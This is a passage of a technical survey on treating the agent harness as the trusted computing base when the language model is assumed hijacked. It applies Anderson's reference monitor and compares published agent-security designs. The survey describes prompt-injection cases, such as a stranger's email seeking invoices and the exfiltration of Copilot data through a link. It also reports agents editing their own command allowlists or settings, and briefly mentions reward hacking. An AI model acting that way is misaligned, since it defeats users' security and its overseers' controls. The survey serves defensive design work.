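# The agent harness as the trusted computing base when the language model is untrusted

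## What has to be trusted when the model is not

An AI agent is a language model joined to ordinary software, called the harness, that acts on the model's output. The harness reads the model's text, works out whether it requests an action such as sending an email or running a program, checks the action against its rules and carries it out. The trusted computing base (TCB) of a computer system is all the hardware, software and configuration that must work correctly for a stated security policy to hold. The term comes from the 1970s and 1980s, when it mostly meant an operating system and the machine under it. The concept matters for agents because anyone who can put text in front of a language model has some chance of steering it. Many designers now assume that an attacker has already succeeded. In that case, any security the agent has must come from the harness and everything beneath it.

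### How an agent acts

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) borrows the software developer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". In the paper's example, a user asks for next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The harness gathers the chat history, any stored memory and a description of each available tool, and sends them to the model with the request. The model replies with a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to run a named operation with given arguments. In this case, the call names the weather tool and gives a location. The harness parses the call, runs the tool, appends the result to the list of messages and sends the longer list back to the model, which may then call the spreadsheet tool. The loop ends when the model signals that the job is complete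 or the harness reaches a step limit.

The model never opens a file or a network connection in this process. The harness and its tools do that, every time.

For *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven such systems, most of them coding agents. They define the harness as everything in an agent except the model, and they find the same seven parts throughout: the loop, the connection to the model provider, the tools, memory and context handling, safety and permission controls, sub-agent coordination, and a way to add extensions. The smallest harness they studied covers all seven in about 100 lines, partly by leaving out sub-agents. A harness in this sense differs from an agent framework, which is a library such as LangChain or AutoGen that a developer imports to build an agent, and from an evaluation harness, which wraps a finished agent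 to test it.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection changes what a model tries to do by planting text in material the model reads. For example, a stranger's email might contain a line asking any assistant program that processes it for copies of recent invoices. If the user has asked for a summary of the inbox, the harness has to show the model that email. The model then receives the user's instruction, the tool descriptions and the stranger's line as text in one list.

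Pirch and colleagues compare the mixing of instructions and data in a language model's input to an old weakness of computer memory, which holds programs and data side by side. Processors gained a way to mark a region of memory as data and block its execution. Language models have no dependable equivalent, and filters for hostile instructions catch only some of them. Security instructions in the prompt are also unreliable, because only the model carries them out and later text can override them.

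Developers also can't simply train the model to ignore instructions it finds while working. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that an agent has to take up new instructions as it works. A tool's documentation, for example, is useful because it changes what the model does. In another of their examples, an agent summarizing an issue on the code-hosting service GitLab discovers that it depends on a second issue and summarizes both, which would probably please the user. An attack differs from this in where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task, and current agents have trouble establishing where an instruction came from.

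Untrusted input can also arrive by routes other than email. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) lists six kinds of input that a harness should treat as data until its permission controls allow otherwise: the model's own output, tool results and web pages, project files, extensions, text from other agents, and anything that starts a turn when no person is present.

### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

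In 1972 the US Air Force had a similar problem with people. It wanted users with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of those users would write their own programs. Until then it had kept outsiders away from the machine and cleared everyone inside to the same level. That arrangement does not protect against a malicious user who has a legitimate account and can run any program. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reported that a panel of specialists had proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach another program, a piece of data or a device against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson set three conditions for the mechanism that performs this check.

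1. It must be tamper proof.
2. It must always be invoked.
3. It must be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured".

The first condition is necessary because a check that an attacker can alter is worthless. Engineers now call the second complete mediation. Anderson drew a consequence from it that is important for agents. If the system suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves meet the first and third conditions, so every exemption adds to the code that has to be correct.

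The third condition makes size a security property, because only the monitor protects the data from a hostile program, and someone must be able to establish that it works in all cases. Anderson's example of failure was GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran without that confinement. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor would have meant verifying 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, judged it virtually impossible to validate systems of even 100,000 instructions, and took "small enough" to mean capable of proof.

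Testing does not show that a system is free of flaws. Anderson argued that if a team of hired attackers finds nothing, the owner has learned only that the system's security is unknown. At the time, no such team was known to have failed to find a flaw. A larger program has more places for mistakes and is also harder to show free of them.

The US Department of Defense (1985) turned these ideas into a standard for rating commercial products, the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, usually called the Orange Book. The Orange Book uses "trusted computing base" for whatever does the enforcing, whether a small kernel or the entire system, so that the term also covers products too large or complex to meet the third condition. Its glossary defines the term as "the totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system", including hardware and firmware. Correct enforcement depends on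 those mechanisms and on administrators entering the right settings, so the configuration has to be trusted too. Anything outside the boundary "need not be trusted to maintain protection". The Orange Book also allows for policies that only application software can enforce because they concern things the operating system does not represent. Many rules for agents are of this sort, since an operating system manages files and network connections but not customers or refunds.

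In this usage, a component is trusted if a fault in it can break the policy, regardless of how reliable the component is. Even a hastily written parser is trusted if the policy depends on it. A language model is untrusted if the policy holds no matter what the model outputs, and passing every safety test doesn't change that. Because a fault in any trusted component can break the policy, a designer wants as few of them as possible.

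### Taking the model out of the trusted set

The argument for moving trust from the model to the harness has four steps.

1. State the policy as a limit on actions, for example that the agent sends mail only to addresses in the address book. Without a policy the question of what is trusted has no answer.
2. Assume that an attacker chooses the model's next tool calls. This is the hijacked-model assumption.
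3. Strike the model from the trusted set, along with everything that works only by influencing the model: the system prompt, the safety training, the warnings in tool descriptions.
4. Follow every route from a tool call to an effect the policy forbids, and write down the code that would stop it. The trusted computing base consists of that code and everything that could alter or bypass it. Where a route has no such code, nothing enforces the policy there.

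Several designs from 2026 start from the second step in almost these terms. *Tether* (2026) applies Anderson's reference monitor to agents that type commands at a terminal, and assumes that the adversary can produce any command and knows the whole policy. *L3M* (2026) assumes that the injection works and the model follows the planted instructions. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) assumes that the model may be a fully cooperating attacker. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) supports the assumption by noting that an agent may propose a harmful call because of an attack, because the model has failed, or in the ordinary pursuit of its task. A harness that withstands an attack also withstands harmful calls from the other two causes, and its designer does not have to determine which one occurred.

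A model that resists most injections can still fail against a persistent attacker. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a monitor that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests, which leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. Real attackers can do better than independent guesses because they can search for inputs that work. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) sensibly argues that a robust model reduces the burden on the other defenses, but that security must not depend on it alone.

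Christodorescu and colleagues observe that many existing agents include the model in the trusted computing base. This makes the base probabilistic, and they doubt that anyone can build provable defenses on it. Their observation describes how developers have built agents, so it does not conflict with the four steps, which concern how to build them. It does show the problem with relying on the model to guard itself. Text can alter the model's behavior, so it fails Anderson's first condition, and nobody can analyze it completely, so it fails the third. The same problem applies to a second model that reviews the first one's requests, a feature Barbaste and colleagues found in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. If the policy depends on the second model's verdict, that model becomes part of the trusted computing base.

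The harness has bugs too, but trusting it instead of the model moves the problem to a kind of component that people know how to examine. Engineers can read deterministic code, test it, repair a flaw so that it stays repaired, and sometimes prove the code correct. These benefits depend on the harness being small and isolated enough, and the early signs are poor. In many of the general-purpose assistants that Pirch and colleagues surveyed, the model interface, tools, memory and file access all run in a single trust domain, so a fault in any of them can undermine the rest. The same researchers warn that moving code out of the core helps only if the code also loses privileges.

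### Two rules for a mail agent

One example is an agent that handles correspondence for a small office. Its mail tool is the only component that holds the account password, and its file tool opens documents in a shared folder. The two tools run as separate processes. The operating system gives the file tool no network access and makes the shared folder read-only for the harness and every process the harness starts. Under the office's two rules, the agent may send mail only to people in the address book and may not delete anything from the shared folder.

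Suppose an attacker takes control of the model through a hostile email and makes it issue a call to send a document to a stranger. To block the call, the parser has to extract the recipient correctly, and the policy code has to compare that recipient with the address book. If a call is approved, the mail tool has to send only to the recipient that was checked. If the parser and the mail tool interpret the recipient field differently, the policy code can approve one address while the mail goes to another. The address book also has to be trusted, as does any program that can add an entry to it. If the model could freely call an "add contact" tool, it could add the stranger to the address book and pass the check.

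Next, the model issues a call to delete the folder's contents. Even if the parser misreads the call, the policy code approves it and the file tool attempts it, the documents survive because the kernel (the core of the operating system) refuses the operation.

| Component | Mail only to known addresses | No deletions in the shared folder |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| Tool-call parser | Trusted | Untrusted |
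| Recipient check | Trusted | Untrusted |
| Address book and anything that can edit it | Trusted | Untrusted |
| Mail tool | Trusted | Untrusted |
| File tool | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| Kernel, its settings and the start-up code that applies them | Trusted | Trusted |

The kernel appears in both columns because the mail rule also relies on it to keep the file tool away from the network and the password. Small changes to the requirements or design alter which components must be trusted. If the office wants the agent to delete files, but only those a person has named, a read-only folder is no longer enough, and the parser, a check on file names and the file tool all become trusted for the second rule. If the developer puts everything into one process with the user's full authority and drops the read-only setting, a flaw in the mail tool could delete documents, and a flaw in the file tool could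 send mail.

Published designs draw the boundary the same way. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* leaves tools outside the trusted computing base except for any part that enforcement needs, as with the mail tool here. In *ActPlane* (2026), a system that enforces rules from inside the kernel, a bug in the rule compiler can weaken the rules an agent writes for itself but not the ones loaded before the agent started. An agent's trusted computing base can only be defined for a particular rule.

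### Harm within the permissions

Even if every trusted component in the mail agent works perfectly, the hijacked model can still write to anyone in the address book. It can ask the bookkeeper to pay a false invoice, or it can send one client's contract to another client. Both messages harm the office, but the policy allows them because they go to known addresses.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* argues that an injection that does real harm must either move private data to an unauthorized destination or trigger a capability that the agent did not have. This is true only if "harm" means a breach of the policy, which assumes that the policy already forbids everything worth forbidding. The misdirected contract fits the first case, provided somebody has recorded which client may see what. The false invoice fits neither, because it contains no secret and the agent was allowed to write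 to the bookkeeper.

The harness cannot ensure that the policy it enforces is a good one. *L3M* acknowledges that its code enforces what a person chose but cannot make the choice a good one. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* likewise leaves a human responsible for picking the right limit, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes among its open research problems how to verify that a policy captures what users and system owners intended.

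The difficulty is worse for agents than for earlier software. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast an agent with a phone app, which does a fixed set of things and can declare its permissions when the user installs it. An agent told to comment on GitLab issue 745 needs permission only to open that page and write in its comment box, but nobody could have written that policy before the request arrived. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs different permissions, and its context now contains text from strangers that could influence any new policy derived from it. The harness can safely clear the context and derive a new policy, but the agent then loses what it had learned about the task.

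## What published designs count as trusted

Many papers on agent security list what is trusted in their designs, but the lists are hard to compare because each design places its checks at a different point between the model and the machine. It helps to first follow a single tool call along that whole route.

### One tool call from the model to the disk

Suppose a user tells an agent to "delete log files older than 30 days". The agent has a deletion tool that takes a folder and a minimum age. The rule to enforce is that the agent may delete only files in the log folder that are more than 30 days old, and only after a person approves the call.

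OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the loop that handles such requests as its coding agent's core logic, which coordinates the user, the model and the tools. In *AGENTAO*, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) give pseudocode for a similar loop in Agentao, a runtime that developers can embed in their own applications. The table follows their order and adds the server that runs the model, the tool itself and the operating system.

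| Component | Receives | Decides | A fault could permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference server | The conversation and the tool descriptions | Which tokens to return | Any tool call, and disclosure of the whole conversation |
| Output parser | The model's text | Which part is a tool call, and with what arguments | A check on one folder and a deletion in another |
| Schema validator | A tool name and arguments | Whether the tool exists and the arguments have the right form | A missing age, which later code might treat as "any age" |
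| Policy check | The validated call and the rules | Whether to allow, refuse or escalate | Deletion outside the log folder, or without approval |
| Approval screen | A call that needs approval | What the person sees, and whether the answer was yes | Approval of one deletion and execution of another |
| Dispatcher | The approved call | Which tool to run, and when | A call that skipped the check, changed after it or ran twice |
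| Tool | The folder and the age | Which files match | Deletion of recent files or of files elsewhere |
| Operating system | Requests to delete particular files | Whether the tool's account may delete them | Deletion of files that the account has no right to touch |
| Return path | The tool's result | What text enters the conversation | A false report, or a secret sent to the model provider |

The first and last rows matter for other rules but not for this one, because the hijacked-model assumption already lets an attacker choose the call. Many agents reach their model through a router, a service that puts several model providers behind one address. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a router ends the agent's encrypted connection and opens another to the provider. The router thus has the entire conversation in plain text, and the agent cannot tell a genuine reply from a substitute.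 *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) studies routers that alter a harmless reply before a coding agent acts on it. A harness that withstands a hijacked model also withstands an altered reply, but it can't keep secrets from a server that receives everything the agent reads. *Kairos* (2026), a design that otherwise treats the whole agent as hostile, assumes that the model provider does not collude with the attacker, so that it can run agents on frontier models.

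The parser is a borderline case. If every later component works from the parser's output, a misread call is just another call the attacker could have made, and the policy check still applies to it. This no longer holds if a later component rereads the original text and interprets it differently.

At the policy check, Agentao first refuses a fixed set of unsafe actions, then anything that changes data while the agent is in read-only mode. Next, it applies the current run's deny rules, the host's rules and the current mode's rules, and the first match decides. If nothing matches, the runtime requests confirmation when the tool's registration requires it, and otherwise allows the call. The labels on tools are therefore part of the policy, because a developer who forgot to mark the deletion tool as needing confirmation could let the call through without any rule approving it.

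An approval screen is useful only if it describes the call accurately. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) cites an earlier observation that coding agents describe their own actions in the approval dialog, and a proposal that separate code should display the real action and tie the approval to it. Even an accurate display can mislead if the approved object depends on something else. The same paper examined the other files that a deployment or policy run reads, and found that in 296 of 542 commits those files changed while the approved file did not. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate of the same name that attaches to existing harnesses and ties each approval to a digest of the tool and its exact arguments. The log folder would still have this problem, because the digest for the deletion call would cover the folder and the age but not the files in the folder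 when the tool runs.

The runtime in *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) narrows this gap by rechecking permissions and other changeable conditions immediately before it hands a call to the tool. It also records its intention before the operation and the outcome afterwards. If it crashes between the two records, it marks the outcome as unknown and does not repeat the call, because the operation may have happened even without a reply. Repeating a payment would do harm, though repeating a deletion may do little.

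The tool must correctly identify which files it will touch. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) evaluates a runtime whose tool adapters run in the same process as the policy engine. A malicious adapter could call the runtime's internal functions or change its shared state, so the design treats adapters as fully trusted. The paper warns that calling them "partially trusted" would obscure the assumption that enforcement depends on.

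The operating system below the tool often adds little protection. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) points out that a coding harness acts under the identity of the person who started it and inherits that person's access to files, credentials and the network. Even a kernel that works perfectly will therefore let the tool delete anything the person could delete, not just old logs. The kernel helps enforce the rule only if someone has given the tool a sandbox or an account with less access.

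### Where each design draws the line

Zhang's Agent libOS grants each agent process capability tokens, unforgeable values that name a resource and permit limited use of it. Its trusted computing base comprises the managers that check these tokens, the code that assembles the runtime, the issuers of authority, the providers that reach files and services, approved extension modules, the Python interpreter, the storage backend, the host operating system and the person who accepts a request. Turning on the desktop interface adds that interface and all its dependencies. The trusted computing base excludes model output, generated tools and repository contents. The list is unusually complete, and several of its items are large general-purpose programs that were not built as reference monitors.

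AGATE's trusted computing base looks smaller. AGATE makes its decisions without a language model and works with three harnesses, DeepSeek Harness, OpenCode and OpenClaw, without changing their code. The trusted base includes the decision code, the adapters, the operator's declarations, and the stored approvals and evidence. Zhang and colleagues also include the parts of the host harness that must intercept calls, deliver genuine approval events and protect the gate's files. They state that AGATE still depends on the rest of the harness, even though they leave it off the list.

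In the tested configurations, DeepSeek Harness let AGATE veto a call before dispatch, while the OpenCode hook could only record its findings. OpenClaw needs a further integration before it can block anything, and the historical measurements on it used recording only. In one of those OpenClaw runs, an effect occurred about 25 seconds after the tool had finished, and no effect event recorded it. The same decision code can therefore enforce a rule on one host but only record violations on another. If the host never reports a bypass, the record may not show a visible gap.

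Agentao's list of trusted components is the shortest. Jin and colleagues trust the host application and the runtime's enforcement mechanism, and assume that the operating system, file permissions and process isolation behave as documented. The trusted base can still be large, because "the host application" includes all of whatever program embeds the runtime, such as a command-line program or a code editor.

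*AGENTKERNEL* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate security layer that controls every path from the agent to its model, tools and storage. The trusted components in its threat model are the layer itself, its three adapters, a registry that issues agent identities, cryptographic primitives and eBPF, the part of the Linux kernel that runs small checking programs. The agent and its model are outside the trusted base. However, the limitations section places two language-model classifiers inside it, one that screens incoming content and one that can judge proposed actions. The paper describes the combined base as large and not yet minimized, and suggests that deterministic checks might eventually replace the second classifier. It leaves machine-checked proofs and a full security evaluation for later, so its guarantees so far rest on arguments about the design.

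A design can remove several rows from the table by checking the effects of tool calls instead of the calls themselves. *Kairos* puts the model, tools, memory and every process they start inside one boundary and inspects only what crosses it. The parser, validator, dispatcher and deletion tool no longer need to be trusted, but the isolation layer, the monitor and the host still do. The disadvantage is that the monitor can detect a file operation but has no reliable information about its purpose. This approach can also require many trusted components. *Tether*, which also works below the harness, lists the kernel, system-call tracing, a filesystem overlay, a network proxy, code that infers the agent's actions, and the proof kernel, compiler and runtime of Lean, the language of its policies and proofs.

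### Whether the model belongs on the list

All of these designs leave the agent's own model untrusted. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) put the model's weights and system prompt first among the trusted components. The others are the sandboxes and validators around the tools, the storage and issuing of credentials, and the index of private documents that the agent searches. Yet they also call the model an "untrusted code generator" and tell operators to assume that it may follow any malicious instruction it receives.

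The two positions are compatible because the survey defines security broadly. It defines the trusted computing base as the components whose compromise undermines the system, and it counts keeping the agent to its intended goals as part of security, along with protecting files and credentials. An attacker who replaced the weights would make the agent stop following those goals. For a harness enforcing the deletion rule, replaced weights would only produce more hostile calls, which the harness has to withstand anyway.

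Christodorescu and colleagues make the more serious argument that training a model never to perform an action gives only a probabilistic guarantee, which varies with the input and the surrounding context. They compare this to building memory protection on a data mark that the processor honors only with some probability. They add that because models compute with continuous values, an attacker can use optimization to find inputs that look harmless but cause a violation.

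Their partial remedy is to correct the model with information that does not depend on it. For example, SkillFence uses a person's browsing history and installed apps to catch a voice assistant's misunderstandings. They leave stronger guarantees as an open problem, and note that an agent in the trusted base might evade the policy through reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a task's scoring to get a high score.

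A case described by Christodorescu and colleagues shows why designers cannot always keep the model out of security decisions. Hidden instructions in a message made Microsoft 365 Copilot collect private data and put it in a link, which sent the data to the attacker when the user clicked it. Christodorescu and colleagues recommend filtering the output and requiring approval for access to sensitive data, but consider both incomplete. Nobody can list every safe web address, so the model still has to make part of the decision about which links to allow.

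Which side is right depends on whether ordinary code can evaluate the rule. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) distinguishes the integrity of data flows from the integrity of judgment. A harness can protect data flows by marking sensitive data when a tool reads it and blocking calls that would send it to an unauthorized destination. Judgment integrity requires every decision in the agent's reasoning to serve the user's objectives. In one of the paper's examples, an agent reviews a submitted manuscript. The review goes through the same tool to the same recipient whether it is favorable or critical, so policy code can't distinguish an honest verdict from a planted one.

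Code can check whether a log file is more than 30 days old, so a rule based on that age doesn't require trusting the model. If the user instead asks the agent to delete the logs that nobody needs any more, and the model picks them, the model is trusted for that choice. If a person who knows which logs matter reviews the selection, some of that trust shifts to the reviewer.

The same test applies to classifiers. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) leaves them outside its trusted computing base but accepts that some policy decisions, such as whether data is sensitive, may depend on them. For those decisions the classifier is trusted, like any reviewing model whose verdict a policy depends on. Agent libOS limits the damage a fooled classifier can do. Its optional classifier can block an automatic approval or send a request to a person, but it cannot grant authority. Automatic approval covers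 only a fixed set of low-risk read and comparison operations that have already passed every deterministic check, so a fooled classifier could let one of these operations skip human review but could not delete a log.

### What the lists tend to omit

The lists cover programs better than they cover the settings, secrets and people those programs rely on. The table shows what each trust statement includes, counting any assumptions stated with it.

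| Design | Configuration | Credentials | Approving human | Update channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent libOS | Provider policies | No | Yes | Only the desktop interface's dependencies |
| AGATE | Operator's declarations | No | Only delivery of the approval | No |
| Agentao | No | No | No | No |
| AgentKernel | Assumed correct | Signing keys | No | No |
| Dehghantanha and Homayoun | System prompt | Storage and issuing | No | No |

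Configuration determines what the enforcement code enforces. In the deletion example, the permitted folder might be one line in a settings file. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a flaw that let Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, edit the file listing the commands it could run automatically. They recommend making such files immutable to the agent and requiring human approval for changes. All three agents that *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) examined could also rewrite their own settings in a bypass mode.

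It isn't always obvious which files count as configuration. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) trusts a user's private settings but not a project's configuration files, because any contributor to the project can change those. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) describes a research group that needed to let a compiler read certain source files while hiding them from the agent. The build files have to be trusted too, because an agent that could edit them could make the build print the protected code. Reviewers may also be unable to tell afterwards which settings applied. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes in a worked example that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does not itself record the full configuration in force when a run starts.

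AgentKernel partly defends against bad settings. Each stage of authorization can only narrow the signed limit set by the stage before it, so a careless operator cannot grant more than the developer allowed. But it does not correct a first limit that is too wide, and Zou and colleagues leave open who should write that limit.

Exposed credentials can make a policy ineffective even if the policy itself is unchanged. *Ring-0 by Default* found credentials in environment variables and configuration files, where every tool process inherits them. A tool that should only delete logs may then have access to a cloud account. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) avoids this by giving the agent no standing administrative credentials and having the infrastructure accept changes only from a separate broker. *CONTINUITY* (2026), a design for passing security information between an agent's components, gives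 one of the fuller lists of trusted components, including the deployment policy, fingerprints of the approved tool descriptions, and the keys and the mechanisms that issue, rotate and revoke them. It also describes the consequences of losing each key. An attacker who steals the key for one stage can impersonate that stage, and one who steals the root key can defeat every guarantee that depends on it.

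Designs differ on which parts of human approval they trust. Agent libOS trusts the person at the moment of approval, whereas *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* places the approval console outside its trusted base but calls it security-relevant. If the rule requires a person's informed consent, a console that shows the wrong action can violate it, and so can a person who approves without reading. *PerMIT* (2026), which protects an agent's long-term memory, is more specific than most about which software it trusts between the user and the agent. This includes the parser, the code that draws the display, and the channel that distinguishes what the user typed from what the user pasted or a tool returned.

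None of the five statements includes the harness's update channel, although Dehghantanha and Homayoun list it in their table of attacks as the place where a supply-chain compromise persists. Zou and colleagues leave signed images of their security layer to future work. Anyone who can publish an update can replace the parser, the policy check and the approval screen together. So can anyone able to change a package that the harness loads into its process, including packages its developers never chose directly.

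## How much code and how many dependencies are trusted

Several current harnesses exceed half a million lines of source code, and one line usually becomes more than one machine instruction. They are therefore far larger than Anderson thought anyone could validate. Harnesses also import packages from other developers, and those packages import more. A rule for an agent rarely depends on every line, but any code that runs in the same process as the enforcement code can interfere with it.

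### The size of eleven harnesses

Barbaste and colleagues give the broadest set of size figures. They read the source of a specific release of each of eleven systems, without running the code. Most of the releases date from July 2026. Anthropic does not publish the source of Claude Code, so they used a copy that had circulated since March 2026 and may no longer match the product. The table groups the harnesses by the approximate size of their main source trees.

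| Approximate lines | Harnesses |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | mini-SWE-agent (Princeton and Stanford) |
| 20,000 to 40,000 | Aider (community project), Mistral Vibe (Mistral AI) |
| 80,000 to 110,000 | OpenHands (OpenHands), Pi (Earendil Works) |
| 500,000 or more | Claude Code (Anthropic), OpenCode (Anomaly), OpenClaw (community project) |
| 600,000 or more | Gemini CLI (Google), Hermes (Nous Research), Codex (OpenAI, about 1.1 million) |

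Together they contain about four million lines of Python, TypeScript and Rust, and Codex alone accounts for more than a quarter of that. By contrast, mini-SWE-agent, a research agent, has a core of about 100 lines. The researchers report sizes only to show orders of magnitude and warn against comparing them across languages and counting methods. The entry for Mistral Vibe also looks out of date, because elsewhere the study lists it at 63,000 lines in July, well above its group.

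OpenClaw is a personal assistant that works through more than 20 messaging services and leaves code editing to other agents. NanoCo, which makes a smaller competitor called NanoClaw, gives a more exact count of OpenClaw's code. Its undated comparison lists 434,453 lines of runtime TypeScript in 3,680 files, with 70 direct runtime dependencies. NanoCo has an interest in making OpenClaw look large and does not explain how it counted, but its total is lower than the one in the table, so it is probably not much exaggerated.

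### Where the code sits and how fast it grows

Very little of a large harness is the agent loop. Dai (2026), in *The Empire, Long Divided, Must Unite*, examined a fixed revision of Pi, a harness known for its minimalism. The loop file has 796 of the repository's 146,170 lines, or about half a percent, and the package around it has 2,368. Dai counted blank lines and comments, which may explain part of the difference from the lower range in the table.

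Barbaste and colleagues found that about three-fifths of OpenCode's source, excluding tests, is client software: the terminal, web and desktop interfaces, and a library that lets other programs control the agent. Codex has at least 100,000 lines of code for connections with client programs, plugins and a real-time voice feature.

A developer can't always exclude interface code from the trusted computing base. OpenCode's interfaces are clients of a server inside the harness, so a flaw in an interface need not affect a rule that the server enforces alone. But if a rule requires a person's approval, the client that displays the tool call and returns the answer is trusted for that rule. If a harness runs its interface in the same process as its policy check, the interface code is trusted for every rule the check enforces.

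Some of the extra code exists for security. A sandbox that works on several operating systems is among the largest parts of a harness by lines of code. In April 2026 the two largest harnesses in the study, Codex and Gemini CLI, were also the only two with such a sandbox, and the researchers concluded that size and isolation were structurally linked. They withdrew that conclusion in July after adding Hermes and OpenCode, which are similar in size but have no operating-system isolation of their own. A large codebase is therefore little indication of how well a harness protects its user.

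The researchers measured growth over about 90 days using copies of eight harnesses they had kept from April. Codex grew from 621,000 lines to about 1.12 million, and from 89 to 126 crates, the units that make up a Rust project. Mistral Vibe grew from 35,600 lines to 63,000. Aider received only 18 commits.

Codex grew by a net of roughly 5,500 lines a day. An auditor who had read every line in April would have covered at most 55% of the July code, and less if OpenAI had rewritten any of the old lines. The additions include a memory system, a plugin marketplace and Guardian, the model that reviews approval requests. At this rate, an analysis of the whole harness would be out of date before anyone finished it. A small enforcement core that rarely changes would avoid this problem, provided the rest of the harness could not alter it.

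### Agent frameworks

None of the eleven harnesses builds its agent on a general-purpose framework. Barbaste and colleagues inspected every dependency list and searched the source for imports of LangChain, LangGraph, LlamaIndex, AutoGen, CrewAI and about ten others. They found none in the code that runs the agents, either then or in a second search three months later. Even Gemini CLI uses neither of Google's own frameworks. The developers wrote their own loops with each language's ordinary asynchronous or sequential features.

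Two cases are borderline. Aider can optionally install LlamaIndex to search Aider's help pages. OpenCode uses the AI SDK from the web company Vercel to connect to models and tools, but coordinates the agent itself. The search did not cover plugins that a harness loads at runtime or renamed private copies of a framework, so it could have missed some uses.

The researchers argue that developers of coding agents avoid frameworks because they want to inspect prompts and failures, and a framework's extra layers obscure both. This is plausible, although the evidence comes from the code and published engineering advice, not from interviews with the developers. For security, avoiding a framework removes a large body of outside code from the process. It also means that eleven teams have each written their own parser, dispatcher and permission check, so a fix in one does not automatically reach the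 others.

The finding does not hold for all harnesses. Dai studied Deep Agents, a harness from the makers of LangChain. Deep Agents relies entirely on LangGraph to run its loop. DeepSeek's harness imports Pi's package for connecting to model providers. Omnigent, a Databricks program that coordinates other companies' harnesses, requires both Anthropic's and OpenAI's agent libraries. Some harnesses now import code from others, so a fault in one can spread to another.

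Many agents outside this group do use frameworks, and two papers from early 2026 report the frameworks' sizes. *A Lightweight Modular Framework for Constructing Autonomous Agents* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2026) used the line-counting program cloc on each framework's core library, excluding tests, examples and documentation. *Declarative by Design, Assistable Only by Convention* (2026) used cloc on the Python files of whole repositories.

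| Framework | Core library lines, Jafari and colleagues (January 2026) | Dependencies, Jafari and colleagues | Repository lines, *Declarative by Design* (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | More than 100,000 | 50 or more | 203,000 |
| LangGraph | About 20,000 | 15 or more | 79,000 |
| LlamaIndex | About 80,000 | 35 or more | Not counted |
| AutoGen | About 40,000 | 40 or more | Not counted |
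| CrewAI | About 15,000 | 20 or more | Not counted |

The two figures for LangGraph differ by a factor of four, even though the papers appeared a month apart and used the same program. Tests and companion packages probably account for most of the difference. Jafari and colleagues reported the lower counts, although higher ones would have favored the rival framework they were promoting, which has about 5,000 lines. Omnigent's count also depends on what is included. It has about a million lines in total, but only about 312,000 are production Python.

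Neither paper covers the OpenAI Agents SDK, and neither separates the packages a framework names directly from its transitive dependencies, which other packages bring in. The second number is the more important one for trust. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) sets out a way to measure it:

1. Install the library in an empty Python environment and count the packages that arrive, apart from the installation tools.
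2. Add up the lines in all their Python files.
3. Check the installed versions against a public database of known vulnerabilities.
4. Count the separate accounts that can publish any of those packages.

The second step misses compiled code, which many Python packages contain. The result also depends on the date, because an installer takes the newest version of each package unless versions are pinned.

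*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) measured 48 open-source projects that together could form a complete AI system. The projects name 4,664 packages directly, and the total rises to 11,508 when indirect dependencies are included. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and the packages add another 309 million, or nearly four lines for every line in the chosen projects. The counts exclude blank lines, comments and generated files. They also omit the indirect dependencies of C and C++ projects, so the real total is higher.

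These 48 projects include software for collecting data, training models and running clusters, which an ordinary agent never loads, so the ratio of four to one should not be applied to a single harness. Even so, an operator who reviews only the chosen projects may leave most of the code unread.

### Why every loaded package is trusted

An operating system gives permissions to whole processes, so every package in a process has the same permissions. When a Python program imports a package, the package's code runs in the program's process and under the same user account. The package can read any file the user can read, open network connections, and read any password or key in the process's memory or environment variables.

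A dependency can also change how other modules work, because Python and JavaScript let one module replace another's functions while the program runs. A package meant only to format dates could replace the harness's policy check with a function that approves everything, and the policy code in the repository would still look correct. In Anderson's terms, a check that shares a process with other packages is tamper proof only if none of those packages modifies it.

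Buggy packages and malicious packages call for different precautions. A bug in the date package affects the enforcement of a rule only if the enforcement code relies on the dates or the bug corrupts memory that other code uses. A reviewer looking for bugs can therefore concentrate on the packages that handle the model's output or help decide on a call. If an attacker controls the date package, its stated purpose is irrelevant, and every package in the process matters equally. Careful design of the harness reduces the risk from bugs but does very little about malicious packages unless it also moves packages into separate processes with fewer permissions.

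### The packages behind a 100-line agent

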